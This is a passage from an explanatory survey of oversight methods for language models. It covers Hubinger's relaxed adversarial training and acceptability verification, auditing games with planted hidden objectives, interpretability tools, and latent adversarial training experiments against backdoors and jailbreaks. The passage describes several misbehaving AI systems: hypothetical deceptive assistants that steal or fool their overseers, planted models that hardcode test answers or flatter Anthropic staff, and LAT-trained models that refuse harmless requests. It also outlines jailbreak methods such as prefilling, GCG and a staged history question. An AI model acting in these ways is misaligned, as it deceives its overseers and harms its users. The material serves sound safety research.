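Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, 1 percent of the model's inputs will arrive after the copying and the model will always misbehave on them, while the next-worst description scores 0.1 percent. If the adversary proposes the copying, training removes the tendency, so the situation almost never arises and the adversary should have proposed something else. If it proposes something else, the tendency survives, and it should have proposed the copying. The adversary can avoid this contradiction by randomizing, proposing the copying nine times out of ten. The copying then has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 percent,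 equal to the alternative, but the tendency stays in the model one time in ten.

Judging the current model as if training stopped now removes the circularity. The copying then scores 1 percent whatever the adversary does, so the adversary proposes it and training removes it. The reader who suggested this also considered counting every moment from now on as deployment, including the rest of training, and having the overseer treat a strange proposal as a warning in itself. Developers would need to keep the description of a removed tendency and test it again, because later training could bring the tendency back. With that precaution, the objection looks like a matter of careful record-keeping, much less serious than the problem of models that learn to pass.

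### Safe models that cannot show it

A strict scheme can still be useful if some good model passes it. Interval bounds reject most ordinary networks, but certified training finds networks that pass, with some loss of accuracy. Hubinger's proposal similarly requires that there be a model, not too hard to find, for which the overseer is confident that the risk of unacceptable behavior is below the threshold. To be useful, this model must also perform about as well as one developers could train without the scheme.

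He thinks acceptable models of this kind probably exist, if behaving acceptably interferes little with performance and acceptable actions are easy to recognize. The difficulty is that the model must be verifiably acceptable. The overseer is unconvinced by default, which is enough to stop a dangerous model, but it must become highly confident before it lets a safe one through.

Suppose the overseer assigns any model it doesn't understand a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in a situation that fits one input in 1,000. The penalty is then 1 in 10,000. To meet a threshold of one in a million, the overseer would have to lower its estimate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, for this situation and every other one about as common. It can't justify that estimate for a model it doesn't understand. A safe opaque model and an opaque model waiting to steal would both get a penalty of 1 in 10,000, and training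 would push both toward whatever the overseer finds easier to understand.

Nobody knows how much this would reduce performance. The reduction might be small, since a truly acceptable model has no reason to resist inspection, and Hubinger expects it to try to make itself transparent. But trying isn't enough if the model's computation is too complicated for anyone to follow, and the most capable models may well be the most complicated. Hubinger calls this condition the most critical of all, and writes that if no method can make a competitive model transparent enough to pass, the approach "seems to have little chance of working".

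## The overseer that has to judge pseudo-inputs

Nobody can run a model on a pseudo-input, so the overseer's verdict is the only evidence of what the model would do there, whereas a verdict about a concrete input can be checked by running the model. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is a person who relies on help from the model being examined. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* separates two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer from misbehaving when the model assisting it misbehaves. The oversight problem is how an overseer that behaves well can turn a misbehaving model into an acceptable one.

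### A model that helps to judge itself

Suppose the invoice assistant already intends to steal, and the person checking it asks it in which situations it might do so. The assistant has reason to name only harmless ones. Hubinger first proposes keeping people involved in the oversight, at least early on, so that the overseer is better aligned and more capable than the model alone. He also notes that the overseer only has to handle the models that training produces along the way. It doesn't need to be able to handle a skilled deceiver if it prevents one from arising.

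He sketches a procedure that uses this, in which developers build the overseer from an earlier version of the model that they trust. Let k be the smallest number of training steps after which the newer model could fool that overseer. The model may begin to misbehave long before that. Before k steps have passed, the overseer runs a binary search over the saved versions to find where unacceptable behavior begins, and developers retrain from just before that point. If k is 1,000, the search takes about ten checks, provided that the behavior persists once it appears.

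Developers also have to update the trusted version, because an overseer that never changes will eventually face a model far more capable than itself. If each version that passes becomes the next overseer, mistakes can accumulate. With an independent 1 percent chance of passing a deceptive model at each handover, the chance of passing at least one in a hundred handovers is 63 percent. Developers would also need to know k in advance, since a model that could fool its overseer would give no sign that they had waited too long.

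### Four conditions on the overseer

Hubinger expects the recursion problem to get easier as oversight improves, so he spends most of his effort on oversight. Developers first choose a limit on the probability of unacceptable behavior in deployment. He then needs four things to hold:

1. If the overseer puts a model's risk below the limit, the real risk is below it.
2. If a model's real risk is above the limit, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
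3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, that the overseer is confident is below the limit.

To judge the risk correctly, the overseer needs a clear idea of what counts as unacceptable and good estimates of how often each kind of situation will arise. To estimate how often a 2030 blockchain will turn up, it has to know how deployment differs from training. But much of the overseer's knowledge comes from the model, and a model that knows these differences can better choose when to misbehave. Hubinger notes that the overseer can remain unsure about most situations, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep every estimate above the limit.

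In principle, a convincing pseudo-input is easy to find because developers can make the set of descriptions as large as they like. The important question is whether a bad model can persuade the overseer to drop its doubts. The overseer's initial uncertainty, which also makes the adversary's search easier, helps here because the model has to earn the overseer's confidence.

An overseer that rejected every model would satisfy the first three conditions, because it would never underestimate a risk and any pseudo-input would convince it. But it would be useless, since no model could pass. This is why Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical.

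He concludes that the overseer has to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. He says this could include the facts the model relies on, the factors that most affect its decisions, and its objective if it has one. To judge a pseudo-input, the overseer also needs to know broadly what the model would do in situations that nobody can create.

### Three routes to transparency

Hubinger lists three ways to get this knowledge. Transparency via inspection means using tools to interpret the trained model's internals. Transparency via training means rewarding the model for being understandable. Transparency via architecture means designing the network so that its parts are easier to understand. He expects that developers will need some combination of the three, and that the methods must keep working as models grow.

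One of his examples combines all three. It rests on the conjecture that the most capable models will be coherent planners. The architecture gives the model separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for plans and its objective. Inspection checks that each part contains only what it should, and training rewards the model for keeping them separate. The overseer of the invoice assistant could then read the objective directly, instead of guessing how the assistant would react to a blockchain. It would still have to confirm that the other two parts are not biased toward any particular goal.

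Hubinger suggests that if capable models don't need to be planners, we could train one that only predicts the world and has no objective. People would study its knowledge with inspection tools and make the decisions themselves. The model would have no goal to hide, but he wasn't sure that people working this way could compete with systems that act on their own.

### Checking a simpler property throughout training

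Around 2020, Hubinger wrote up a research agenda called acceptability verification, which requires less of the overseer. The 2019 scheme works only if a bad model cannot persuade the overseer that it is good. The later agenda is based on the assumption that a deceptive model might succeed, so the aim is to prevent training from ever producing one. Throughout training, the overseer checks for a simpler property that rules out deception. The leading candidate for that property was again myopia.

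Let S mean that a model is not catastrophic, A that it has the simpler property, and O that the overseer believes it has the property. The agenda's two basic requirements are

$$A \Rightarrow S, \qquad (S \text{ and } O) \Rightarrow A$$

The property must exclude catastrophic models, and the overseer must be right whenever it approves a model that isn't catastrophic. Neither requirement covers what the overseer concludes about a catastrophic model.

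The approach therefore needs a buffer of models that are harmless but fail the check. An invoice assistant that has begun to plan a few payments ahead might be one of them. No single training step can be large enough to cross the buffer, and training must always push a model inside it back toward models that pass. Training must also start from a safe model, which isn't guaranteed if developers begin with a large pretrained one.

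Hubinger worried that the buffer could disappear. A weak model that becomes deceptive does so badly and gets caught, so the buffer looks reliable early in training. A more competent model might become deceptive and hide it in the same step. Even if the overseer notices the deception, further training may only teach the model to hide it better, so Hubinger wants training to avoid detectable deception too.

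A wider buffer makes a jump less likely but excludes more models that are safe and useful. Hubinger stopped work on the agenda before finishing it, and his views had shifted by the time the write-up became public.

### When to treat a discovery as a near miss

In his February 2018 post, Christiano gave a reason to think that inspection could reveal malign failures in particular. A malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent builds intelligence only into parts of a model that do something during training. The dangerous part must therefore also be active on training data, where inspectors can observe it, even though it does no harm there.

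He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always comply, so tests of their behavior reveal nothing. Looking inside their heads might show that they comply only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

Christiano was more cautious about what developers should do with such a discovery. If they repeatedly find failures and train them away, they may remove the ones they can understand and leave the ones they can't. Suppose inspectors can recognize one failure in five on average, and repairing those does nothing about the rest. Inspections will eventually come back clean because no recognizable failures are left, but the other four-fifths will remain.

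He advises developers to train against discovered failures only if they have a great deal of faith in the tools. If they feel at all unsure, he says, they should treat one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The discovery is then evidence about the whole training process, whereas ordinary adversarial training treats it as one more example to learn from. Following this advice would be expensive, especially since an overseer that judges a million pseudo-inputs may raise many false alarms, and someone would have to decide which ones justify starting again.

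Acceptability verification trains on the overseer's verdicts, so it avoids the problem Christiano warned about only if the models in the buffer are not yet deceptive and the overseer doesn't misread them.

### Games with a planted secret

Researchers can measure how well inspection works only if they know what there is to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and other teams try to uncover it. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found it without knowing beforehand what it was.

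People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic then built AI auditors that could repeat it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early guesses. Combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high because the researchers developed the agents on this same game.

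The training data gave auditors an important clue that real misalignment may not leave behind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder audit without that clue. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that describes a target model's activations in text and one that tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Auditors with this tool found the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of runs, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without it, even with other interpretability tools.

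That is a large improvement, though the auditors still failed in more than five runs out of six. In both versions, they succeeded if they named the cause of habits the model already showed. An auditor who knows the motive can probably guess what the model would do in other situations, but the game doesn't test these guesses.

*AuditBench* is the broadest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to teach each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor could always chat with the target, and most setups added one more tool.

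| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model chooses the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all ran the target on many varied inputs. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but made auditors slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. The honesty tool often made targets admit to problems they didn't have, so auditors wasted time on false leads.

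Auditors also sometimes missed a behavior despite having relevant evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The auditors used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, and found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. But they then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the hardcoding.

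One planted behavior resembles a hidden trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated other users normally. Auditors rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Auditors followed this up and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

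This is encouraging for relaxed adversarial training because a model revealed its own cue to an adversary. But the auditor could then test the cue by posing as an Anthropic researcher and observing the target's response. If the cue had been a 2030 blockchain, which the auditor couldn't have produced, the overseer would have had to judge the target's reaction without seeing it.

### Predicting runs that nobody has seen

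*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested that kind of judgment on ordinary behavior. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses to prompts, mostly from real users, then edited each prompt to find the cause. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

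A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. It could not run the edited prompt. In some trials it could use one of three tools that read the target's activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

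None of the tools helped the predictor do better than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It also held after another AI spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never connected the two. Among edits that changed the behavior, the autoencoder's text included the causal link only 0.6 percent of the time.

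This bears on Christiano's hope for inspection. He may be right that the machinery behind a malign failure is active on training data, but a tool can show that the machinery is active without showing what it would do under other conditions. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack this information or the tools fail to extract it. If the activations lack it, an overseer would have to study the network's weights or circuits. Karvonen and colleagues add that planted behaviors tend to leave unusual content in the activations, which may explain why the same kinds of tools did better in auditing games.

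Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give some evidence that the information is missing. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description of its activations whether the mark had misled the model. The researchers checked this by removing the mark and asking the question again. Performance on this test did not improve after early training, and changes to the autoencoder that raised most other scores did not help. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

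Descriptions can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the true description of an activation won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent alternatives that falsified one, two or four of its claims, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The training objective explains this, since it rewards descriptions that tell activations apart and doesn't check each claim. An overseer that relied on these descriptions could recognize the general subject of a model's reasoning and still be misled about the detail that determines whether the model is safe.

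These tools seem more useful for judging tests that developers have already run. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic's autoencoder descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16 percent of the time, although it never wrote this down, compared with under 1 percent for real conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that rewriting test inputs to be more realistic lowered the measured suspicion, as it should if the measurement tracks something real. An overseer could give less weight to a clean result from a test that the model recognized, but would still need another way to estimate how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

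Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the measured results of prompt edits, then asked them whether new edits would change their own behavior. Training substantially improved the models' predictions, including on prompts from a different source. The trained models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone.

Hubinger builds the overseer from the model partly because the model should be best at identifying which cues affect it. One study tested for this advantage by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no sign of the advantage. A larger model might have some, and earlier studies with planted hints disagree on whether models have it. The data for this kind of training also come from running the edited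 prompts, which is impossible for an input that contains a blockchain from 2030.

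## Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer observes how a model behaves when its internal activations are altered, whereas an overseer of pseudo-inputs has to predict what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create. The trainer runs the model on an ordinary input and alters its latent state, the vector of activations that the network computes on the way to its output. The rest of the network then finishes the computation, and the trainer corrects any bad behavior that results. Nobody has to describe a situation that would have produced the altered state, and such a situation may not exist.

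### The Agent and the Surgeon

Since at least 2018, researchers had trained image classifiers against altered activations to help them withstand small input changes. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn presented the method as a form of relaxed adversarial training. In his account, a relaxed adversary may offer any evidence that the model is capable of a large loss, and an altered activation that leads to bad behavior is such evidence.

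Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, and the Surgeon searches for a change to the Agent's activations that makes the loss large. The trainer then updates the Agent while holding the change fixed.

His main example is a model that defects only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. An adversary that can only choose inputs has to solve the problem to trigger the defection, while the Surgeon only has to find the part of the network that registers a solution and activate it. In the same way, the Surgeon could make the invoice assistant act as if it had seen a 2030 blockchain.

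The Surgeon needs limits, because if it could set the activations in the final layer, it could make any language model print any word, and every model would fail. Jermyn suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change at most about 10 percent of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He expected researchers to find good limits by experimenting on small models, since a Surgeon that always wins is easy to notice. A Surgeon that is too weak is much harder to notice, because its results look the same whether the Agent is safe or has a real failure the Surgeon can't reach.

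A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* described such a case. Suppose one activation is very large if the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared in the model's input and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes can't directly make it large. It would have to find many small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. Jermyn agreed with the concern and wanted the limit to depend on how large the network's weights allow an activation to become.

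Jermyn also thought LAT would fail against a model that is already robustly deceptive, because such a model might scramble its internal computation so that the Surgeon couldn't exploit it. He therefore wanted to use LAT from the start of training. He had a weak suspicion that early deception consists of a circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior, and that the Surgeon could find the switch. One reader pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually. Another asked why LAT wouldn't push the Agent toward scrambling, which also defeats the Surgeon. Jermyn agreed that it pushes in that direction, and he didn't know whether training would find scrambling more easily than real robustness.

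### The algorithm

The method splits a network into an early part f, which turns an input x into a latent state f(x), and a later part g, which turns the latent state into an output. For an input x with the desired output y, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Compute f(x).
2. Add a change δ with length at most ε, run g on f(x) + δ, and measure the loss.
3. Use projected gradient descent, as in image attacks, to search the ball of radius ε for the δ that raises the loss most.
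4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights of both f and g to lower the loss at f(x) + δ.

Written as one objective over all training examples, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights of f and g. The only difference from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is where δ enters. For language models this is a practical advantage. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't move a word by a small step, but activations vary continuously.

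In this untargeted version, the adversary accepts any departure from the desired output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for cases in which developers know what kind of failure they want to prevent. Its adversary pushes the model toward a particular bad output ỹ:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \sum_i L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big)$$

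For the invoice assistant, y would be a payment to the supplier and ỹ a payment to the thief. A targeted adversary searches for states in which the assistant steals, whereas an untargeted one might stop at a state in which it writes nonsense. The developers have to know that theft is the danger, but not what would trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the activations at the prompt's positions, usually in four evenly spaced layers. They stabilize the process by mixing in ordinary training or penalizing drift from the original model.

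As with images, the search yields only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, so LAT doesn't produce a certificate even for the latent ball it trains on.

### Tests against attacks left out of training

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tests whether LAT protects models against failures that their developers did not foresee. The activation perturbations are only a training method, meant to help the finished model withstand kinds of input that nobody tried during development. The threat model does not include an attacker who can alter activations.

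In each of three tasks, they planted eight backdoors, which they call "trojans", by training a model on poisoned data. They then trained it further on clean data without triggers, using either ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random changes to the latent state of the same size as LAT's. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent words at the network's input.

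The image task used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and the ImageNet collection of photographs. A 64 by 64 pixel patch triggered four of the backdoors, and a feature that occurs naturally in some pictures triggered the other four. After the further training, Casper and colleagues attacked the model with 18 of the 20 methods in a published collection, leaving out the two that resemble the attacks used in training.

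Every run trades some accuracy on clean images for robustness, so they repeated the training with several perturbation sizes and compared the best available trade-offs, known as the Pareto frontier. Every point on the frontier came from LAT. The area under the frontier measures how good the trade-offs are, and LAT's improvement in this area exceeded that of ordinary adversarial training by the following amounts.

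| Task | What the model had to withstand | LAT's extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Images | Backdoors with a patch as trigger | 68% |
| Images | Backdoors with a natural feature as trigger | 1.5% |
| Classifying text | Handwritten attacks | 1.1% |
| Classifying text | Planted backdoors | 1.0% |

The 68 percent figures partly reflect a weak competitor, because most models produced by ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the held-out attacks than before that training. They are not the share of failures that LAT removed. Against natural-feature triggers, LAT did almost no better than ordinary adversarial training. These triggers are arguably closer to the ones that worry alignment researchers, since nothing about the input looks foreign.

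The text classifier was trained on the injury data from Redwood's high-stakes reliability study, and Redwood's contractors wrote the attacks by hand. LAT improved the most balanced trade-offs but was not better in every case.

For text generation, the researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open language model, on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense string. They then continued training on 10,000 desirable examples only. They did this with two datasets, using the same backdoors in both. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other.

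In some runs, further training made a backdoor stronger, so that the model produced the nonsense more readily after the keyword. This happened with LAT, ordinary adversarial training and even random perturbations. Developers who did not know the keyword would not have noticed, because the model's behavior on clean data doesn't reveal the change.

The comparison also gives LAT an advantage that developers couldn't reproduce. Casper and colleagues tried perturbing several layers and kept one with high clean and robust performance, but developers can't measure robustness to a failure they haven't foreseen. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to configure.

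### The jailbreak experiment

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. To test targeted LAT against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues collected harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Their starting point was refusal training, which moves a model toward the refusals and away from the harmful answers. They compared this with three stronger defenses:

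- R2D2 trains on concrete attack strings, which a search builds by swapping tokens in a suffix to the request.
- Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the vectors that represent the input words.
- The full method adds targeted LAT at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to embedding-space training.

They ran six attacks on each model. The simplest was to send the harmful request unchanged. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for tokens that make the model comply. The last attack combined GCG with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges before the request. An automatic grader judged whether the model had complied.

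The results for Llama-3-8B-instruct, in percent, were as follows.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Full method with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success of AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Success of many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
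| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The full method reduced the success of every attack that still worked on the model after refusal training, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 2.6 points. The Llama-3 experiment has no run with embedding-space training alone, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from LAT. In an additional comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

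On Llama-2-7B-chat, the full method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 as many passes through the network and about 1/36 of the GPU hours. This efficiency is the most practical argument for searching among activations instead of tokens.

Some jailbreaks still worked. Without any optimization, Sheshadri and colleagues got instructions out of a trained Llama-3 model by saying that they were learning about 20th-century history, asking about the history of the Molotov cocktail, and then asking how to make one. The low success rates therefore apply only to the six attacks tested and don't show how many other prompts would succeed.

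### LAT as a baseline in 2026

Several 2026 papers compare their own defenses with LAT, which usually does well against attacks. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them with suffixes. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 58 percent of the time against R2D2 and 2 percent against LAT, which used about 1/22 of the computation per training step. LAT's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 95 percent, compared with 100 percent for R2D2.

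The side effects look much larger in chat models. In *Latent Personality Alignment* by Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), LAT reduced the success of five attacks on Llama 2 to zero and of a sixth to 1 percent. But the model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4 to 7.7 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues reported minimal side effects on the same base model, so the size of the side effects seems to depend heavily on the setup or on how researchers measure them.

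LAT also increases refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, found that the rate of such refusals rose from 10.0 to 38.4 percent on Llama 3 after targeted LAT. Le and colleagues measured 99.6 percent on a set of especially hard cases. A model that refuses nearly everything passes every jailbreak test even if it still has harmful capabilities, so a zero attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

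The new papers mostly change what the adversary pushes the model toward or reduce the computation needed for its search. Le and colleagues train on 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests, with the adversary pushing the model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. On Llama 3, this gave nearly the same protection as LAT and kept mathematics accuracy at 73.7 percent, compared with 45.8 percent under LAT. On Llama 2, the suffix attack GCG still succeeded 34 percent of the time, only slightly below the 40 percent for the original model.

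He, Lin and colleagues reduce LAT's computation without changing the adversary's aim. The search for perturbations takes about two-thirds of that computation, so they run it on a pruned copy of the network and transfer the results to the full one. They also train only a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights. Together these changes reduce computation by 29.6 percent on average, but the GCG attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rises from 2 to 15 percent.

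Chen and colleagues argue that LAT's adversary is too narrow because each round produces one perturbation that leads to one kind of harmful answer. They search for 512 directions at once and add each to an early layer at a fixed strength. The search maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix of resulting changes in a later layer. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the changes are big and point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 give about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The directions they found led to direct compliance, role-playing, code and answers in other languages.

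Some researchers combine LAT with other protections. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) adapt it to stop a model from repeating confidential text word for word, and add a separate monitor to catch paraphrases.

None of these papers derives its perturbation radius from the inputs that the defense should withstand. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran LAT with a Euclidean radius of 6.0 at the word embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. In their comparison, LAT reached the highest safety on three of four models, but it reduced usefulness by a fixed amount that developers can't adjust after training. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their radius by trying several values. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know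 no principled way to choose it. People can look at a perturbed image and judge whether its label should still hold, but they can't do this with a vector of activations.

### What a latent ball has to contain

LAT could support a worst-case guarantee only if its balls contained the latent states that real failures produce. More exactly, for every input x′ in the stated set on which the model would fail, there must be a training input x such that

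$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

If this holds, and g behaves acceptably at every point of every ball, then the model behaves acceptably on the whole set. Both f and g change during training, so the condition has to hold for the finished network.

Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks, partly because the latent space includes states that no input can produce. This is correct if the adversary may choose any latent state. If the adversary is limited to a ball around the model's activations, the ball includes some impossible states but may exclude states that real inputs produce. Interval bounds avoid this problem because their boxes contain every state that the allowed inputs can produce.

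For example, suppose a model causes harm whenever a coordinate t of its latent state is at least 3. Ordinary prompts give t = 0, and the trigger gives t = 10.

- With a radius of 2, the adversary never reaches the harm. It reports no failure, and a loss that penalizes only failures leaves the model unchanged.
- With a radius of 4, the adversary finds the harm, but training only has to make values of t up to 4 safe. The model can pass by moving its threshold from 3 to just above 4, and the trigger still works.
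- With a radius of 10, the ball contains the trigger's state. It also contains every other change of length 10, some of which may erase what the prompt asked for and make a perfectly safe model fail.

Coverage is harder than an example with one coordinate suggests. If a trigger changed each of 4,096 activations by 1, the new state would lie at a Euclidean distance of 64 from the old one, far outside a radius of 6. The latent state of a prompt also has one vector for each token, so a ball around the state of a 20-token invoice contains only states of 20-token inputs. It excludes the state of an input with a 2030 blockchain in it, which is thousands of tokens longer.

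The radius also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If f multiplies t by 100 and g divides it by 100, the model's output stays the same on every input, but the harm now starts at t = 300, out of reach of an adversary with a radius of 4. Training could therefore lower the loss by stretching the activations that matter. Casper and colleagues tried measuring each activation relative to its usual spread, which would counter some stretching, and saw no clear difference in results. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range that occurs in the current batch. In the example, if no activation in a batch of ordinary prompts exceeds 2.9, clipping keeps t below 3 at any radius.

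A guarantee would also require a proof that covers the whole ball. Interval bounds could start at a latent layer as easily as at the input, although for a large language model they would probably be far too loose to pass anything. He, Lin and colleagues prove something more modest. Their defense corrects the activations at the last L tokens of an input, and they assume that it brings each attacked activation vector back to within a distance ε_LAT of its clean value. Then the attention output o at the last position of the next layer (the information it gathers from all the tokens) satisfies

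$$\|\hat o - o\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{LAT}}\big(B_V + M_V L_\alpha (B_Q + L\,B_K)\big)$$

where ô is the output under attack. B_V, B_Q and B_K bound the layer's weight matrices, M_V bounds the vectors that attention averages, and L_α limits how fast the attention weights can change.

The bound holds for every attack confined to those L tokens, but it covers only one step inside the network, not the final answer. The theorem also assumes a small ε_LAT, which is the hard part, and doesn't show that training achieves this on attacks nobody has tried.

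### Moving the threshold or removing the circuit

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind the bad behavior, which would also protect the model against failures outside the perturbation ball.

The example shows how training inside the ball could repair a failure well outside it. The model causes harm whenever the score h = w·t + b is at least 0, and initially w = 1 and b = −3. With a radius of 4, the adversary sets t = 4, where h = 1. Each step of gradient descent then lowers w four times as much as b. When h reaches 0 at t = 4, w is about 0.76 and b about −3.06. The trigger at t = 10 still causes harm, because h is about 4.6 there. But if training continues to lower h until it is below −1.9 at t = 4, w falls below 0.32 and the trigger stops working.

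The repair works because the same weight controls the harm at t = 4 and at t = 10. If the harm at t = 10 came instead from a separate unit that computes relu(t − 8), training in the ball would not change that unit, because its output and gradient are 0 everywhere there. The RSA-2048 activation that the commenter described could work like this.

The experiments give some support for removal. In the image task, LAT weakened backdoors whose patches never appeared in the further training, and it improved robustness to 18 attacks unlike those used in training. Targeted LAT also removed backdoors from language models that ordinary training had left in place.

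A test of forgetting was less favorable to LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to lose dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them up to 20 times on a single batch of two examples of the forgotten material. This restored an average of 74.7 percent of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9 percent with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but probably did not erase it, since two examples brought back more than half. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude only that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they leave analysis of the underlying mechanisms to future work.

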